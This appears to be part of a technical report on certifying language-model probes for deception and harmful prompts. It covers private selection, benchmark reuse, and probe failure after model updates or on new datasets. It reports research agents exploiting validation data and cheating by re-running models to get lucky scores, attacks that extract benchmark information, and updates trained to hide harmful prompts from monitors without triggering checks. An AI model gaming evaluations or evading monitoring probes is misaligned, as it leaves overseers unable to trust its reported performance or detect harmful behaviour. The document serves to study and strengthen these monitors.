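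Training the probes on the protected transcripts is worse, because changing one transcript would alter the weights of all fifty probes, and each probe's hit count could then move by far more than 1. The weights also contain information about the transcripts, so choosing probe 17 privately wouldn't make its released weights private. The easiest remedy is to train on other data. Otherwise, the team can train each probe privately, for example with DP-SGD, which caps each example's influence on every training step and adds noise.

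The team must then choose among privately trained probes without using up too much privacy. If each training run is $\varepsilon$-private, training $K$ probes and releasing the best can cost as much as $K\varepsilon$. Liu and Talwar (2018), in *Private Selection from Private Candidates*, reduce this to $3\varepsilon$ by making the number of runs random:

1. The procedure picks a candidate at random, trains it privately and records its score.
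2. It then stops with a fixed probability, or goes back and picks again.
3. When it stops, it releases the best probe so far.

Papernot and Steinke use a different distribution for the number of runs, which lowers the total privacy loss to $2\varepsilon$. For fifty probes with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ each, the total falls from 5 to 0.3 with the earlier method and 0.2 with theirs. These totals limit average inflation to 35 and 22 points. Both limits are still large, so each run would need a much smaller $\varepsilon$. The procedure may also stop before it tries the best candidate. For DP-SGD, *Privacy Profiles for Private Selection* (2024) gives tighter privacy accounting that allows about three times as many candidates.

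The list also has to be finite, or the team has to restrict the candidates enough to make it finite. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations has infinitely many possible weights, so $\ln K$ is infinite. If the team allows only 100 values per weight, there are $100^{4096}$ candidates, and keeping the expected loss to at most 5 points would take about 7.5 million transcripts. If the team instead fixes three directions in the activations beforehand and allows 100 possible weights for each, there are a million candidates, and it needs about 5,500 transcripts for the same limit.

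Finally, each record must be one independent unit. If 100 transcripts come from 20 templates with five variants each, replacing one template changes five transcripts. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per transcript is then 0.5 per template, and the limit on average inflation rises from 10.5 to 65 points. The team should treat each template as one record and score a probe by the share of the template's variants that it flags. That leaves 20 records, far too few for a useful private choice at $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

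### AUROC and thresholds chosen from the data

The exponential mechanism needs a limit on the score's query sensitivity, the most that the score can change when one record changes. This is unrelated to a probe's sensitivity to deception. A hit rate over $n$ transcripts has a query sensitivity of $1/n$. If the query sensitivity is $\Delta$, the mechanism picks each probe with probability proportional to $\exp(\varepsilon\,\text{score}/(2\Delta))$, so a larger $\Delta$ makes the choice more random. Some scores, such as log loss, have no limit, because one transcript can add an arbitrarily large loss if the probe is very confident and wrong about it. A team can fix this by capping each transcript's loss.

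AUROC compares every deceptive transcript with every honest one. With $n_+$ deceptive and $n_-$ honest transcripts, replacing one deceptive transcript changes up to $n_-$ of the $n_+n_-$ comparisons, which changes the AUROC by up to $1/n_+$. Replacing an honest one changes it by up to $1/n_-$. The smaller class therefore sets the query sensitivity. A dataset with 38 deceptive transcripts and 10,000 honest ones has a query sensitivity of 1/38. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit on the loss from choosing among fifty probes is then more than 1, the full range of AUROC.

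Using 1/38 also requires the team to fix the number of transcripts in each class beforehand and treat it as public. Query sensitivity is normally a worst case over all possible datasets, including one with a single deceptive transcript, where one replacement could move the AUROC from 0 to 1. The team can't use the sensitivity for its own dataset instead, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data (*Accuracy Gains from Privacy Amplification Through Sampling for Differential Privacy*, 2021). Smooth sensitivity, a measure that changes only gradually from one dataset to the next, can avoid some of the worst-case noise.

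Publishing the full ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every threshold, can also break privacy. *Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (2014) gives the example of an attacker who knows everything in the test set except one label. The attacker can try each possible label and see which one reproduces the published curve.

Sensitivity at a threshold chosen from the same data can be even less stable than AUROC. Suppose a team sets the threshold just above the second-highest score among 100 honest transcripts, so that only one is flagged. The two highest honest scores are 0.95 and 0.60, and all the deceptive transcripts score between 0.70 and 0.90, so the probe catches all of them. If the team replaces one low-scoring honest transcript with another that scores 0.95, the threshold rises above 0.95 and sensitivity falls from 100% to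 zero, however many deceptive transcripts there are.

The team can avoid this by setting the thresholds on separate honest data. It can also list each combination of probe and threshold as a candidate and score it by its hit rate minus a penalty for false alarms, fixing the size of the penalty beforehand. Fifty probes with 20 thresholds each make 1,000 candidates. If the score's query sensitivity is 1/10,000, the limit on the loss is 1.4 points.

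### PrivCert and statements about a private dataset

*PrivCert* (Takahashi and Hiraoka, 2026) similarly separates proposing candidates from testing them. It studies reports about confidential data, which might include a statement like "Users frequently discuss medication side effects". A private text generator can produce such a statement without showing how many records support it. The paper's main method has three steps.

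1. It generates candidate statements without looking at the private data, for example by filling fixed templates with topics and sentiments from a public list.
2. For each statement, it computes the share of records that support it, adds Laplace noise, and subtracts a margin to get a lower bound.
3. It releases the statement only if the lower bound reaches a threshold fixed beforehand.

With 10,000 records, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a 5% error chance, the margin for one statement is about 0.2 points. If fifty statements share the same privacy budget equally, the margin for each rises to 11.5 points. Takahashi and Hiraoka prove that, in the worst case, the uncertainty must grow in proportion to the number of statements, at least under pure privacy and when any combination of statements can be true of a record. Choosing one probe from a list is much easier, because the loss grows only with $\ln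 K$. As with probes, the method can certify only candidates that someone has proposed.

PrivCert's certificate, however, is a claim about the records in the dataset, while a probe's certificate is a claim about the population they came from. If fifty probes each catch 80% of transcripts in the population, the luckiest might catch 88 of the 100 in a dataset. The claim that this probe catches at least 85% of transcripts is then true of those 100, regardless of how the probe was chosen, but false of new transcripts. A team that adapted PrivCert to probes would still need to account for sampling error and for how it chose the probe.

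### Testing the chosen probe on the same transcripts

After choosing a probe with differential privacy, a team may want to test it on the same transcripts. Max-information measures how much the choice reveals about the data, and so how much stricter this test must be. If the max-information is $k$ bits, learning which probe won makes no dataset more than $2^k$ times as likely as before. Any bad event, such as an inadequate probe passing its test, is therefore at most $2^k$ times as likely as on fresh data. With approximate max-information, the probability can exceed this bound by at most $\beta$.

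Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, turn this into a correction for p-values. A p-value is the chance of a result at least as good as the observed one if the probe is inadequate. To keep the overall error chance at $\alpha$, the team lets the chosen probe pass only if its p-value is at most

$$\frac{\alpha - \beta}{2^k}.$$

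This correction is needed because bounds for private averages don't apply to p-values, which have much higher query sensitivity. With 10,000 transcripts, changing one transcript can shift the hit rate by only 0.01 percentage points, but the p-value for a 75% target by up to 0.9 percentage points.

For a pure private choice on independent transcripts, Dwork and colleagues prove that

$$k \le \log_2 e\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2 n}{2} + \varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{n\ln(2/\beta)}{2}}\right).$$

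With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $n = 100$ and $\beta = 0.005$, this gives 3.2 bits. A 5% test then needs a p-value of at most 0.0048. Dividing the 5% error chance among all fifty probes would give a stricter cutoff of 0.001. But the privacy cutoff shrinks as $n$ grows, and above about 230 transcripts it is the stricter one. The table gives the approximate hit rates needed to certify a sensitivity above 75%.

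| Deceptive transcripts | Probe named in advance | Any of fifty listed probes | Private choice with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83% | 89% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 76% | 76% | 80% |

The private choice has an easier pass mark only when there are so few transcripts that the choice is mostly random. With 230 transcripts, the mechanism would choose the 90% probe from the earlier example about 17% of the time.

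Max-information is more valuable when there are too many possible outcomes for counting them to give a useful correction. A probe with 4,096 weights stored at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits to describe, so a correction based on description length would be too large to be useful. If the team trained that probe privately on 1,000 transcripts with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a max-information of about 15 bits. That correction would be manageable, although a probe trained with so much noise might not work well.

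### Pure and approximate privacy

Approximate privacy, where $\delta$ is above zero, lets a team make many private choices with a smaller total $\varepsilon$. Under pure privacy, 1,000 choices with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ each add up to 1. Under approximate privacy with $\delta = 10^{-15}$, the total is about 0.26. The reduction is small for shorter sequences, such as 100 choices with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ each, where the total is 0.84 instead of 1.

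However, $\delta$ allows rare outputs that reveal a great deal, and the original max-information bound covered only pure privacy. The 2016 paper by Rogers and colleagues extends it to approximate privacy when the records are independent. Both the max-information and the additional error chance then include a term of order $n\sqrt{\delta/\varepsilon}$. With 10,000 transcripts, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, that term is about 32, ignoring constants. A bound on an error chance is informative only if it is below 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee in this case. Lowering $\delta$ to $10^{-15}$ reduces the term to 0.001.

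The order of the steps matters too. Rogers and colleagues use error-correcting codes to construct a case in which a short exact answer, followed by an approximately private analysis, reveals the entire dataset. The private analysis would be safe if it came first, but the records may no longer be independent given the short answer. So a team that learns whether a probe passed an exact test, and then makes an approximately private choice on the same transcripts, can't rely on this theorem. Pure privacy allows either order, but without independence the limit on max-information rises to $\varepsilon n\log_2 e$ bits. For 100 transcripts and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 14.4 bits instead of 3.2.

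## Automated search that keeps scoring candidates on the same benchmark

Private selection needs a finished list of probes, which doesn't exist when a program uses the scores of earlier probes to write each new one. AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind, works this way. A language model edits a program, an automatic evaluation scores the result, and the highest-scoring programs become examples for the next edit.

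In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for better probe architectures. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. AlphaEvolve started from an ordinary attention probe and tried about 2,500 architectures in one run.

It trained each candidate on 70% of the available short attacks and ordinary short prompts, and used the rest to set a threshold. It then scored the candidate by its worst weighted error,

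$$\max\{200F_{\text{ordinary}},\; 40F_{\text{long}},\; 6.7F_{\text{cyber}},\; 4M_{\text{short}},\; 4M_{\text{long}}\},$$

where $F$ is a false positive rate and $M$ is the share of attacks missed. Flagging 0.2% of ordinary prompts therefore costs as much as missing 10% of attacks. (The paper's main text leaves false alarms on long prompts out of the score, while an appendix gives them the weight of 40.)

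After the search, the researchers chose one early and one late architecture from those that had set a new best score during the run. They retrained each with 100 random seeds, kept the seed with the lowest validation error, and evaluated it on nine test sets. The final training, validation and test splits share no prompts. However, the search had already scored candidates on some long-context data, which the paper otherwise reserves for testing.

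| Error on test data | Attention probe (starting point) | Late AlphaEvolve probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 10.0% | 9.7% |
| Long-context attacks missed | 87.9% | 4.8% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 11.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 43.4% | 27.6% |
| Overall weighted error | 3.53% | 2.53% |

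By far the largest gain is on long-context attacks, which counted towards the search score. Luck can't explain most of it, because the published percentages fit a test set of 231 such attacks, and with that many, the best of 2,500 equally good probes would look at most about 13 points better than it is. A real improvement is also plausible because both chosen architectures use the highest-scoring tokens instead of an average, so a short attack doesn't get lost in a prompt of nearly a million tokens. But the 4.8% may be optimistic. Kramár and colleagues argue against serious contamination because the architecture also did well with another model on other tasks. The original attention probe did equally well there, though, and that comparison didn't test the long prompts on which the search had received feedback.

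The overall error fell by 28%, whereas the chart of the search run shows the gap to a perfect probe shrinking by about half. The two figures use different weights and training data, and the researchers also believe much of the early progress came from random seeds that happened to suit the score. They reduced this noise by training each candidate with several seeds, but that doesn't remove luck in the validation prompts, which were the same for every candidate.

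The published error bars for the probes also show only how much the result would vary if the researchers trained probes with another 100 seeds. They leave out the noise from a finite test set, which a certificate has to include.

For future searches, Kramár and colleagues recommend starting with a small run, checking why held-out metrics lag behind the optimised score, and then doing a larger run. This is sensible engineering, but from the second run onwards those held-out metrics are part of the selection data.

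### The Ladder

In 2015, Blum and Hardt proposed a rule called the Ladder for leaderboards that accept many submissions. If a new submission beats the best score so far by a set margin, the evaluator publishes the new score, rounded. Otherwise, the evaluator publishes the old best score again.

Suppose the margin and the rounding are both 5 points. The best score can then improve at most 20 times, however many probes the search submits. Over 2,500 submissions, there are at most about $2^{165}$ possible histories, compared with about $2^{25{,}000}$ if the evaluator reported every exact score on 1,000 transcripts. Keeping the final probe's score within 10 points of its true value would take about 5,900 deceptive transcripts by the description-length argument used for SparseValidate, compared with over 860,000 if the evaluator reported every exact score.

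The Ladder also defeats the earlier trick of combining 200 worthless probes by vote. It returns the same result for nearly every worthless probe, so the team can't tell which ones to reverse.

### What changes when there are many scores

The Ladder assumes one score and therefore one best submission. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, study leaderboards with $d$ criteria, where users can weight the criteria as they like. After each submission, the evaluator has to give only the best score so far under the requested weights. If $n_\star$ is the smallest test set that allows this for $k$ adaptive submissions at a fixed accuracy and confidence, then

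$$n_\star = \begin{cases}\Theta_d(\log k) & \text{for any fixed } d,\\ \Theta(\sqrt{k}) & \text{when } d \ge C\log k,\end{cases}$$

where $\Theta$ means "grows in proportion to" and $C$ is a constant. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles $\log k$ but multiplies $\sqrt{k}$ by ten. The square-root rate is the price of accurately answering every adaptive question, so with enough criteria, reporting only the best scores saves almost nothing.

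With more criteria, more models in a row can each become the best so far. Suppose three models have error rates of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. With equal weights, the second model beats the first by 0.1. If only the second task counts, the third model beats both others by at least 0.3. Allouah and Duchi define frontier capacity as the length of the longest sequence in which each new model can become the best by a given margin under some weighting. With one criterion and a margin of 0.1, the capacity is 11. With many criteria, it can grow exponentially in $d$.

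An adversary can use each record to learn the answer to an arbitrary question about the hidden data. It prepares a sequence of models, each of which will be the best under some weighting, and adds a small error to each model that depends on the answer. Because each model sets a record, the evaluator has to report its score, and the adversary can infer the answer from it. The square-root rate holds even if the evaluator names only an approximately best model and every weighting is fixed in advance.

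Probe developers often report results on many evaluation families, and the dataset by Hollinsworth and colleagues has 28. A probe that is mediocre on average across 28 families may still be the best for a reader who mainly cares about falsified reports. For 2,500 submissions, $\log_2 k$ is about 11, so 28 isn't obviously a small number of criteria. But the theorem doesn't give a usable value for $C$, so a team can't use it to determine whether 28 families are enough to reach the square-root rate.

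The team can avoid the worst case by restricting comparisons. If it allows them on only one family at a time, the frontier capacity is

$$1 + d\lfloor 1/\gamma\rfloor$$

for a margin of $\gamma$. That gives 561 for 28 families and a 5-point margin, and 21 for a single average with fixed weights. A team could therefore let the search see only the average, and report the breakdown by family from fresh data.

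Allouah and Duchi also attacked snapshots of four language model benchmarks. They submitted "routers", each of which used a random rule to choose which of two language models answered each prompt. LiveBench received 2,048 routers and each of the other benchmarks received 32,768. They tested two forms of feedback. The first revealed a router's score on each task unless an earlier submission was at least as good on every task and better on one. The second revealed a router's average score only when it set a new record. The attack then used majority vote to combine the rules that looked good from this feedback into a final router. The table shows how often this final router ranked first on the reused data but not on held-out data.

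| Benchmark | Feedback by task | Records for the average only |
|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 100% | 61.2% |

The final router never ranked first on the held-out data. Even the restricted feedback often produced a false winner, partly because any improvement, however small, counted as a record. Requiring an improvement of more than 0.5 points on HELM Capabilities cut the rates to 66.8% and 8.4%. The attack shows that real benchmarks have this weakness, but the attack was deliberate, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development encounters it.

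### REUSE and exact tests of each improvement

REUSE, Sun and colleagues' method for AI systems that modify themselves, compares every candidate with the current system in each round. It divides its allowed chance of error among the possible histories of accepted changes. It needs no new transcripts for later candidates, unlike the running bets that allow new candidates during a test.

For probes, the comparison would use only the deceptive transcripts on which the two probes disagree. If there are $M$ of these and the new probe catches $n_+$ of them, the p-value is

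$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big).$$

A new probe that is no better than the current one wins each disagreement with a chance of at most one half, so this test is exact for any sample size. In round $t$, after $p$ accepted changes, each of the $K$ candidates gets an error chance of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the total error chance. REUSE spends part of this on the test and the rest on a lower bound for the size of the improvement. With a total of 5%, eight candidates per round and an equal division between the two parts, the first round requires a p-value of at most 0.0008. A probe that wins 30 of 40 disagreements just misses this, and one that wins 31 passes.

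The standard becomes much stricter as the search goes on. By round 100, after five accepted changes, the p-value has to be below about $3\times10^{-21}$. If two systems disagree on 10% of 10,000 test cases, the smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect rises from about 1.2 points in the first round to 3.1 points in round 100. With 300 deceptive transcripts, a new probe in that round would have to catch at least 69 that the current probe misses, and still catch all those the current probe catches. That is impossible if the current probe already catches 80%, because it misses only 60. Choosing one candidate on development data before each test lowers the required number of additional catches from 69 to 51.

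Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a forest-cover classification task. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier. It could learn from 20,000 development examples, and the evaluation set had either 2,000 or 10,000 examples. The researchers ran each method 30 times at each size and checked the accepted changes on 50,000 other examples. Up to 20.7% of the changes accepted under competing methods weren't real improvements, compared with none under REUSE. REUSE's final classifier was within 0.04 percentage points of the best competitor's.

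The competing methods accepted many useless changes but still produced equally good classifiers. In this experiment, reusing the evaluation set did more harm to claims about individual improvements than to the final classifiers. The large development set probably also helped, because it gave the search a second source of feedback that didn't use up the evaluation set.

REUSE guarantees improvements over the starting system, not an absolute level of sensitivity. A team could guarantee an absolute level by also certifying the starting probe on the same transcripts, which is valid because that probe was fixed before anyone used them. If the starting probe's sensitivity is certified to be at least 70% and REUSE guarantees a total improvement of at least 5 percentage points, the current probe's sensitivity is at least 75%. The chance that this conclusion is wrong is at most the sum of the error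 chances of the two guarantees.

### Research agents and short descriptions

A search may use thousands of scores and still end with a strategy that can be described in one sentence. For example, the early AlphaEvolve architecture takes the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions and adds up the results with learned weights. Few probes have descriptions that short, so the chance that one of them fits the benchmark by luck is limited.

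Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested this idea in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, using research agents based on Claude Opus. An "explorer" agent developed a model while receiving scores on a validation set. Another agent compressed the explorer's strategy into a short prompt. A new "reproducer" agent then received only that prompt, the training data and some starter code, and tried to build an equally good model. If it succeeded, the prompt must have contained everything useful that the explorer had learned from the validation set.

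Across eight datasets, including image classification and language modelling, prompts of 32 tokens largely reproduced the explorers' results. One strategy for training a language model worked about as well when compressed to 16 tokens but did worse at 8, when the prompt lost details such as the batch size.

The researchers also gave some explorers access to the validation data and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was then more than 10% better than the result on held-out data. Those gains disappeared when a reproducer had to work from a short prompt. Using failure to reproduce as the test for exploitation caught all the exploiting checkpoints and wrongly flagged 9% of the honest ones. This is good evidence that the method can detect direct exploitation of the data, but weaker evidence that it can detect a search that overfits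 slowly through scores alone. The router attack suggests that compression could also detect that slower overfitting, because a 32-token prompt can't list which of thousands of random rules to keep.

For a prompt of at most $B$ tokens from a vocabulary of $|V|$, the reproduced model's validation score is within

$$\sqrt{\frac{(B+1)\ln|V| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of its true score with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 32 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples, the margin at 95% confidence is about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues call the formula loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. It also covers only the reproduced model, so a team that relied on it would have to deploy that model and not the explorer's original. Finally, the reproducer mustn't have learned about the validation set in some other way. That is hard to guarantee for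 famous public benchmarks, because the language model may have read during training about what works on them.

In a second experiment, explorers learned after each submission only whether it had beaten the best score so far. This is a variant of the Ladder with no margin and no published scores. These explorers did as well as or better than those that saw exact scores. With 5,000 validation examples, 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 300 deceptive transcripts, the same formula gives about 10 and 19 points.

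### Held-out benchmarks in automated alignment research

The Anthropic Fellows project by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to train other models to behave better. For each of ten problems, such as deception or sycophancy, five agents worked in parallel and proposed roughly 150 training methods. Each problem had three kinds of benchmark:

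- Three to five hill-climbing benchmarks gave the agents a score after every attempt.
- General capability tests disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's other skills.
- A held-out benchmark checked whether the improvement carried over. The agents never saw its scores or even its name, and the operating system blocked their access to its data.

The top method on the hill-climbing benchmarks beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten problems. The agents' search hadn't used those held-out results, but the researchers then compared the leading methods and picked the one with the highest held-out score for further testing. They acknowledge that this made the held-out benchmark validation data. Their clean test was Petri, in which a language model, here Claude Sonnet 4.6, both invents the scenarios and judges the responses. They also tried the chosen methods on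 larger models. The held-out results there aren't entirely fresh, because the same benchmark had guided the choice, but Petri audits of the larger models also favoured the chosen methods over the untrained models.

The inflation from this choice is probably small. The benchmarks have about 200 examples on average. At that size, if three independent methods each had a true score of 80%, picking the best would inflate its score by about 2.4 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best of 150 on the hill-climbing benchmarks adds more. Of the 39 methods that the researchers classified as cheating, 26 were attempts by agents to get a higher score by chance by re-running the same model, and one of these reached the top three.

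Petri scores give some idea of how much the last stage of hill-climbing helped. For deception, where lower scores are safer, a method near the bottom of the leaderboard scored 8.1, one near the middle 5.4, and the winner 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1, respectively. Either selection inflation or real improvements that get smaller near the top would produce this pattern, and four audited methods per problem are too few to tell them apart.

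Chen and colleagues also write that the agents can't overfit a benchmark because they never see its test examples. That is too strong, since the router attack works from scores alone. The agents received separate scores for every hill-climbing benchmark, which is the richer kind of feedback. But they made far fewer submissions than the attack did, and each submission was a trained model instead of a random rule.

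Using several benchmarks helped against mismatch. When the agents tried to reduce prompt injection using only one benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On the other two hill-climbing benchmarks for the same problem, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the score on the other worse.

### What little overfitting implies for a certificate

Studies of ordinary benchmark reuse are more reassuring than the theory. Allouah and Duchi cite two from 2019. In one, researchers collected new test data for well-known image benchmarks. Accuracy shifted, but improvements from one model to the next largely carried over to the new data. The other study covered more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a data science platform, and found little evidence of severe overfitting.

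These findings are consistent with the theory, which gives the amount of data a test needs to withstand any possible sequence of submissions. Ordinary researchers don't try to extract the test set, and they may respond mainly to clear improvements, much as the Ladder would make them. They also tend to submit similar models that can be described briefly. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues suggest research agents often behave the same way. But an automated search can react to tiny differences in thousands of scores, so a team shouldn't assume its search will be equally harmless.

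Even if it is, the evidence doesn't certify a probe. In the image studies, the models' accuracy shifted but their ranking mostly held. That is enough to choose a model, but a certificate states an absolute number. If two probes fall from 85% and 80% to 75% and 70% on new data, the first is still better, but a claim that it catches at least 80% is false. Part of the drop may come from harder test cases rather than benchmark reuse, but the claim would be false for the new cases either way.

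The agents in the compression experiments mostly used validation sets of 5,000 to 50,000 examples. With 300 deceptive transcripts, random errors are about four times as large as with 5,000 examples, so a search can raise its score much more by fitting noise.

A low average rate of overfitting also doesn't limit the chance of error for a particular probe. It is still a good reason to let a search reuse its benchmark to find candidates, as long as the team then certifies the winner on a fresh split.

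## Certified probes on new datasets and updated models

Even a certificate from a fresh split applies to only one model and one population. Let $s_M(x)$ be the probe's score when model $M$ reads transcript $x$, and let $T$ be the threshold. The certificate is a lower bound on

$$\theta(M,P) = \Pr_{x\sim P}\big(s_M(x)\ge T\big),$$

where $P$ is the population of deceptive transcripts that the team sampled. If the company switches to a new model $M'$, or the transcripts start to come from a different population $P'$, the probe's sensitivity becomes $\theta(M',P)$ or $\theta(M,P')$. The old bound is still correct for $\theta(M,P)$, but that is no longer the sensitivity the team needs to know.

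### Updating the model under a fixed probe

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* measures how probes perform when only the model changes. The researchers trained linear probes to flag harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then ran each probe, with its threshold unchanged, on a newer version of its model. They covered 16 public updates to models with at most 9 billion parameters and tested two of the updates on a second dataset, for 18 cases in total. In most of the first nine cases, the update turned a base model, trained only to predict text, into one that follows instructions. The other nine cases are mostly later releases or training stages of instruction-following models.

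The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows six of the cases.

| Update | False positive rate multiplied by | Harmful prompts caught, before and after | AUROC, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to Instruct | 17.4 | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3%, 68.1% | 0.920, 0.921 |
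| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 1.03 | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Tulu 3 8B, between training stages | 0.78 | 82.5%, 77.8% | 0.987, 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, while AUROC barely changed. AUROC stays the same if an update raises every score equally. If benign scores are normally distributed, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations would put about 15% of benign prompts above that threshold.

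Sensitivity rose in all ten cases where false alarms at least doubled, so a lower bound on sensitivity would have stayed true while a bound on false alarms became false. Sensitivity fell in four of the 18 cases, and in those a tighter bound would have been more likely to become false. If the team had certified each probe on 100 harmful prompts, usually only the certificate in the last row would have become false, because the other three bounds would have been loose enough to stay true. With 4,000 prompts, each bound would have been about one point below the old sensitivity, and all four would usually have become false.

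The researchers propose a check that needs no new labels. The team runs its stored benign prompts through the updated model and compares the mean and standard deviation of their scores before the update ($\mu_0, \sigma_0$) and after it ($\mu_1, \sigma_1$). The estimated change in the false positive rate is

$$G = \frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)},$$

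where $\bar\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution above $z$. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, it caught 91.8% of the cases where the false positive rate had at least doubled or halved, and cleared 89.8% of the others. A rule based on large drops in AUROC caught 1.9%. Simply counting how many stored benign prompts now exceed the threshold did about as well as the proposed check, with 93.6% and 88.6%. The count is easier to explain and directly gives an exact bound on the false positive rate.

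Neither method measures sensitivity, because both use only benign prompts. In one experiment, the researchers trained updates to hide harmful prompts of a chosen category from the probe. For one of three categories, detection fell by at least 10 points in three of five attempts without setting off the label-free check or the AUROC rule. Testing on labelled harmful prompts that the attacker hadn't seen revealed the drop each time, although the researchers designed that test after scoring the attacks.

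The count of 11 damaged cases is only a rough guide to how often updates damage probes. The researchers set the cutoffs at 2 and 0.5 after seeing some of the scores, and four of the ten increases were close enough to 2 that a different split of the benign prompts could have put them below it. With a 5% target instead of 1%, only six of the 18 cases crossed a cutoff. The two groups of nine also differ in both update type and prompt format, so the study can't show which explains the greater damage in the first group. When the researchers tested the second group with probes that read only the last position of the formatted prompt, three false positive rates fell by at least half and none doubled, so the same update can raise one probe's false positive rate and lower another's.

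The training data can matter more than the amount of training. The researchers trained Mistral 7B for 25, 100 or 400 steps, either on ordinary instructions or on examples chosen to make it safer. On a logarithmic scale, safety training moved the false positive rate five to seven times as far from its target as ordinary training did. After 25 steps on one safety dataset, the rate at the worst-affected layer was 21 times the target, compared with 1.6 times for ordinary instructions. The researchers ran each version once, on one model, so the exact multiples are uncertain. Training can also harm behaviour it wasn't aimed at. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, training against one prompt-injection benchmark worsened the score on another.

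The choice of probe also depended on how the researchers split the selection data. For the second group, they repeated the selection while keeping near-duplicate prompts on the same side of the split. This changed the chosen layer or training setting in 10 of 20 cases, but the candidates were nearly tied, and each change made a difference of at most 0.0032 in AUROC. Two of the changes affected probes in the main results, and neither moved its case across a cutoff.

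### Testing on datasets the probe has never seen

A new dataset can cause larger failures than a new model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets that totaled 105,000 prompts. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation and 0.997 on separate test sets from the same sources. Fomin then left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest, and tested on the one left out. The AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the gap between ordinary cross-validation and this leave-one-dataset-out test was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

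The same-source test sets probably didn't reveal the problem because a probe could often get the right answer by identifying which dataset a prompt came from. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. A certificate based on data from the same sources wouldn't reveal the problem either, as with the layer-4 deception probe.

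David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, ran the same test on 29 datasets with 168,440 prompts. Accuracy varied across held-out datasets with a standard deviation of about 0.25 to 0.30 (25 to 30 percentage points). They contrast this with about 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation, but that figure appears to be for AUROC, which averaged 99.80% with a standard deviation of 0.01 percentage points. Accuracy also measures different things on different datasets, since it equals sensitivity on the nine with only malicious prompts and one minus the false positive rate on the 13 with only benign prompts.

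Sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate gives a fairer comparison. A linear probe that reads the last token of the user's message had a sensitivity of 97.4% in ordinary cross-validation. On the seven held-out datasets with both attacks and benign prompts, its sensitivity averaged 38.9% and ranged from 0.5% to 93.5%, even though David and colleagues reset the threshold for each dataset. Resetting the threshold kept the false positive rate at 1%, but the probe still missed attacks that scored similarly to benign prompts.

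The probe with the best overall accuracy can be the worst choice for a particular dataset. Of five designs tested on held-out datasets, one that picks out the highest-scoring tokens had the best overall accuracy, at 82.1%, and the linear probe had the lowest, at 77.5%. But on InjecAgent, a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the linear probe detected all 1,020 attacks, while the probe with the best overall accuracy detected 6.6%.

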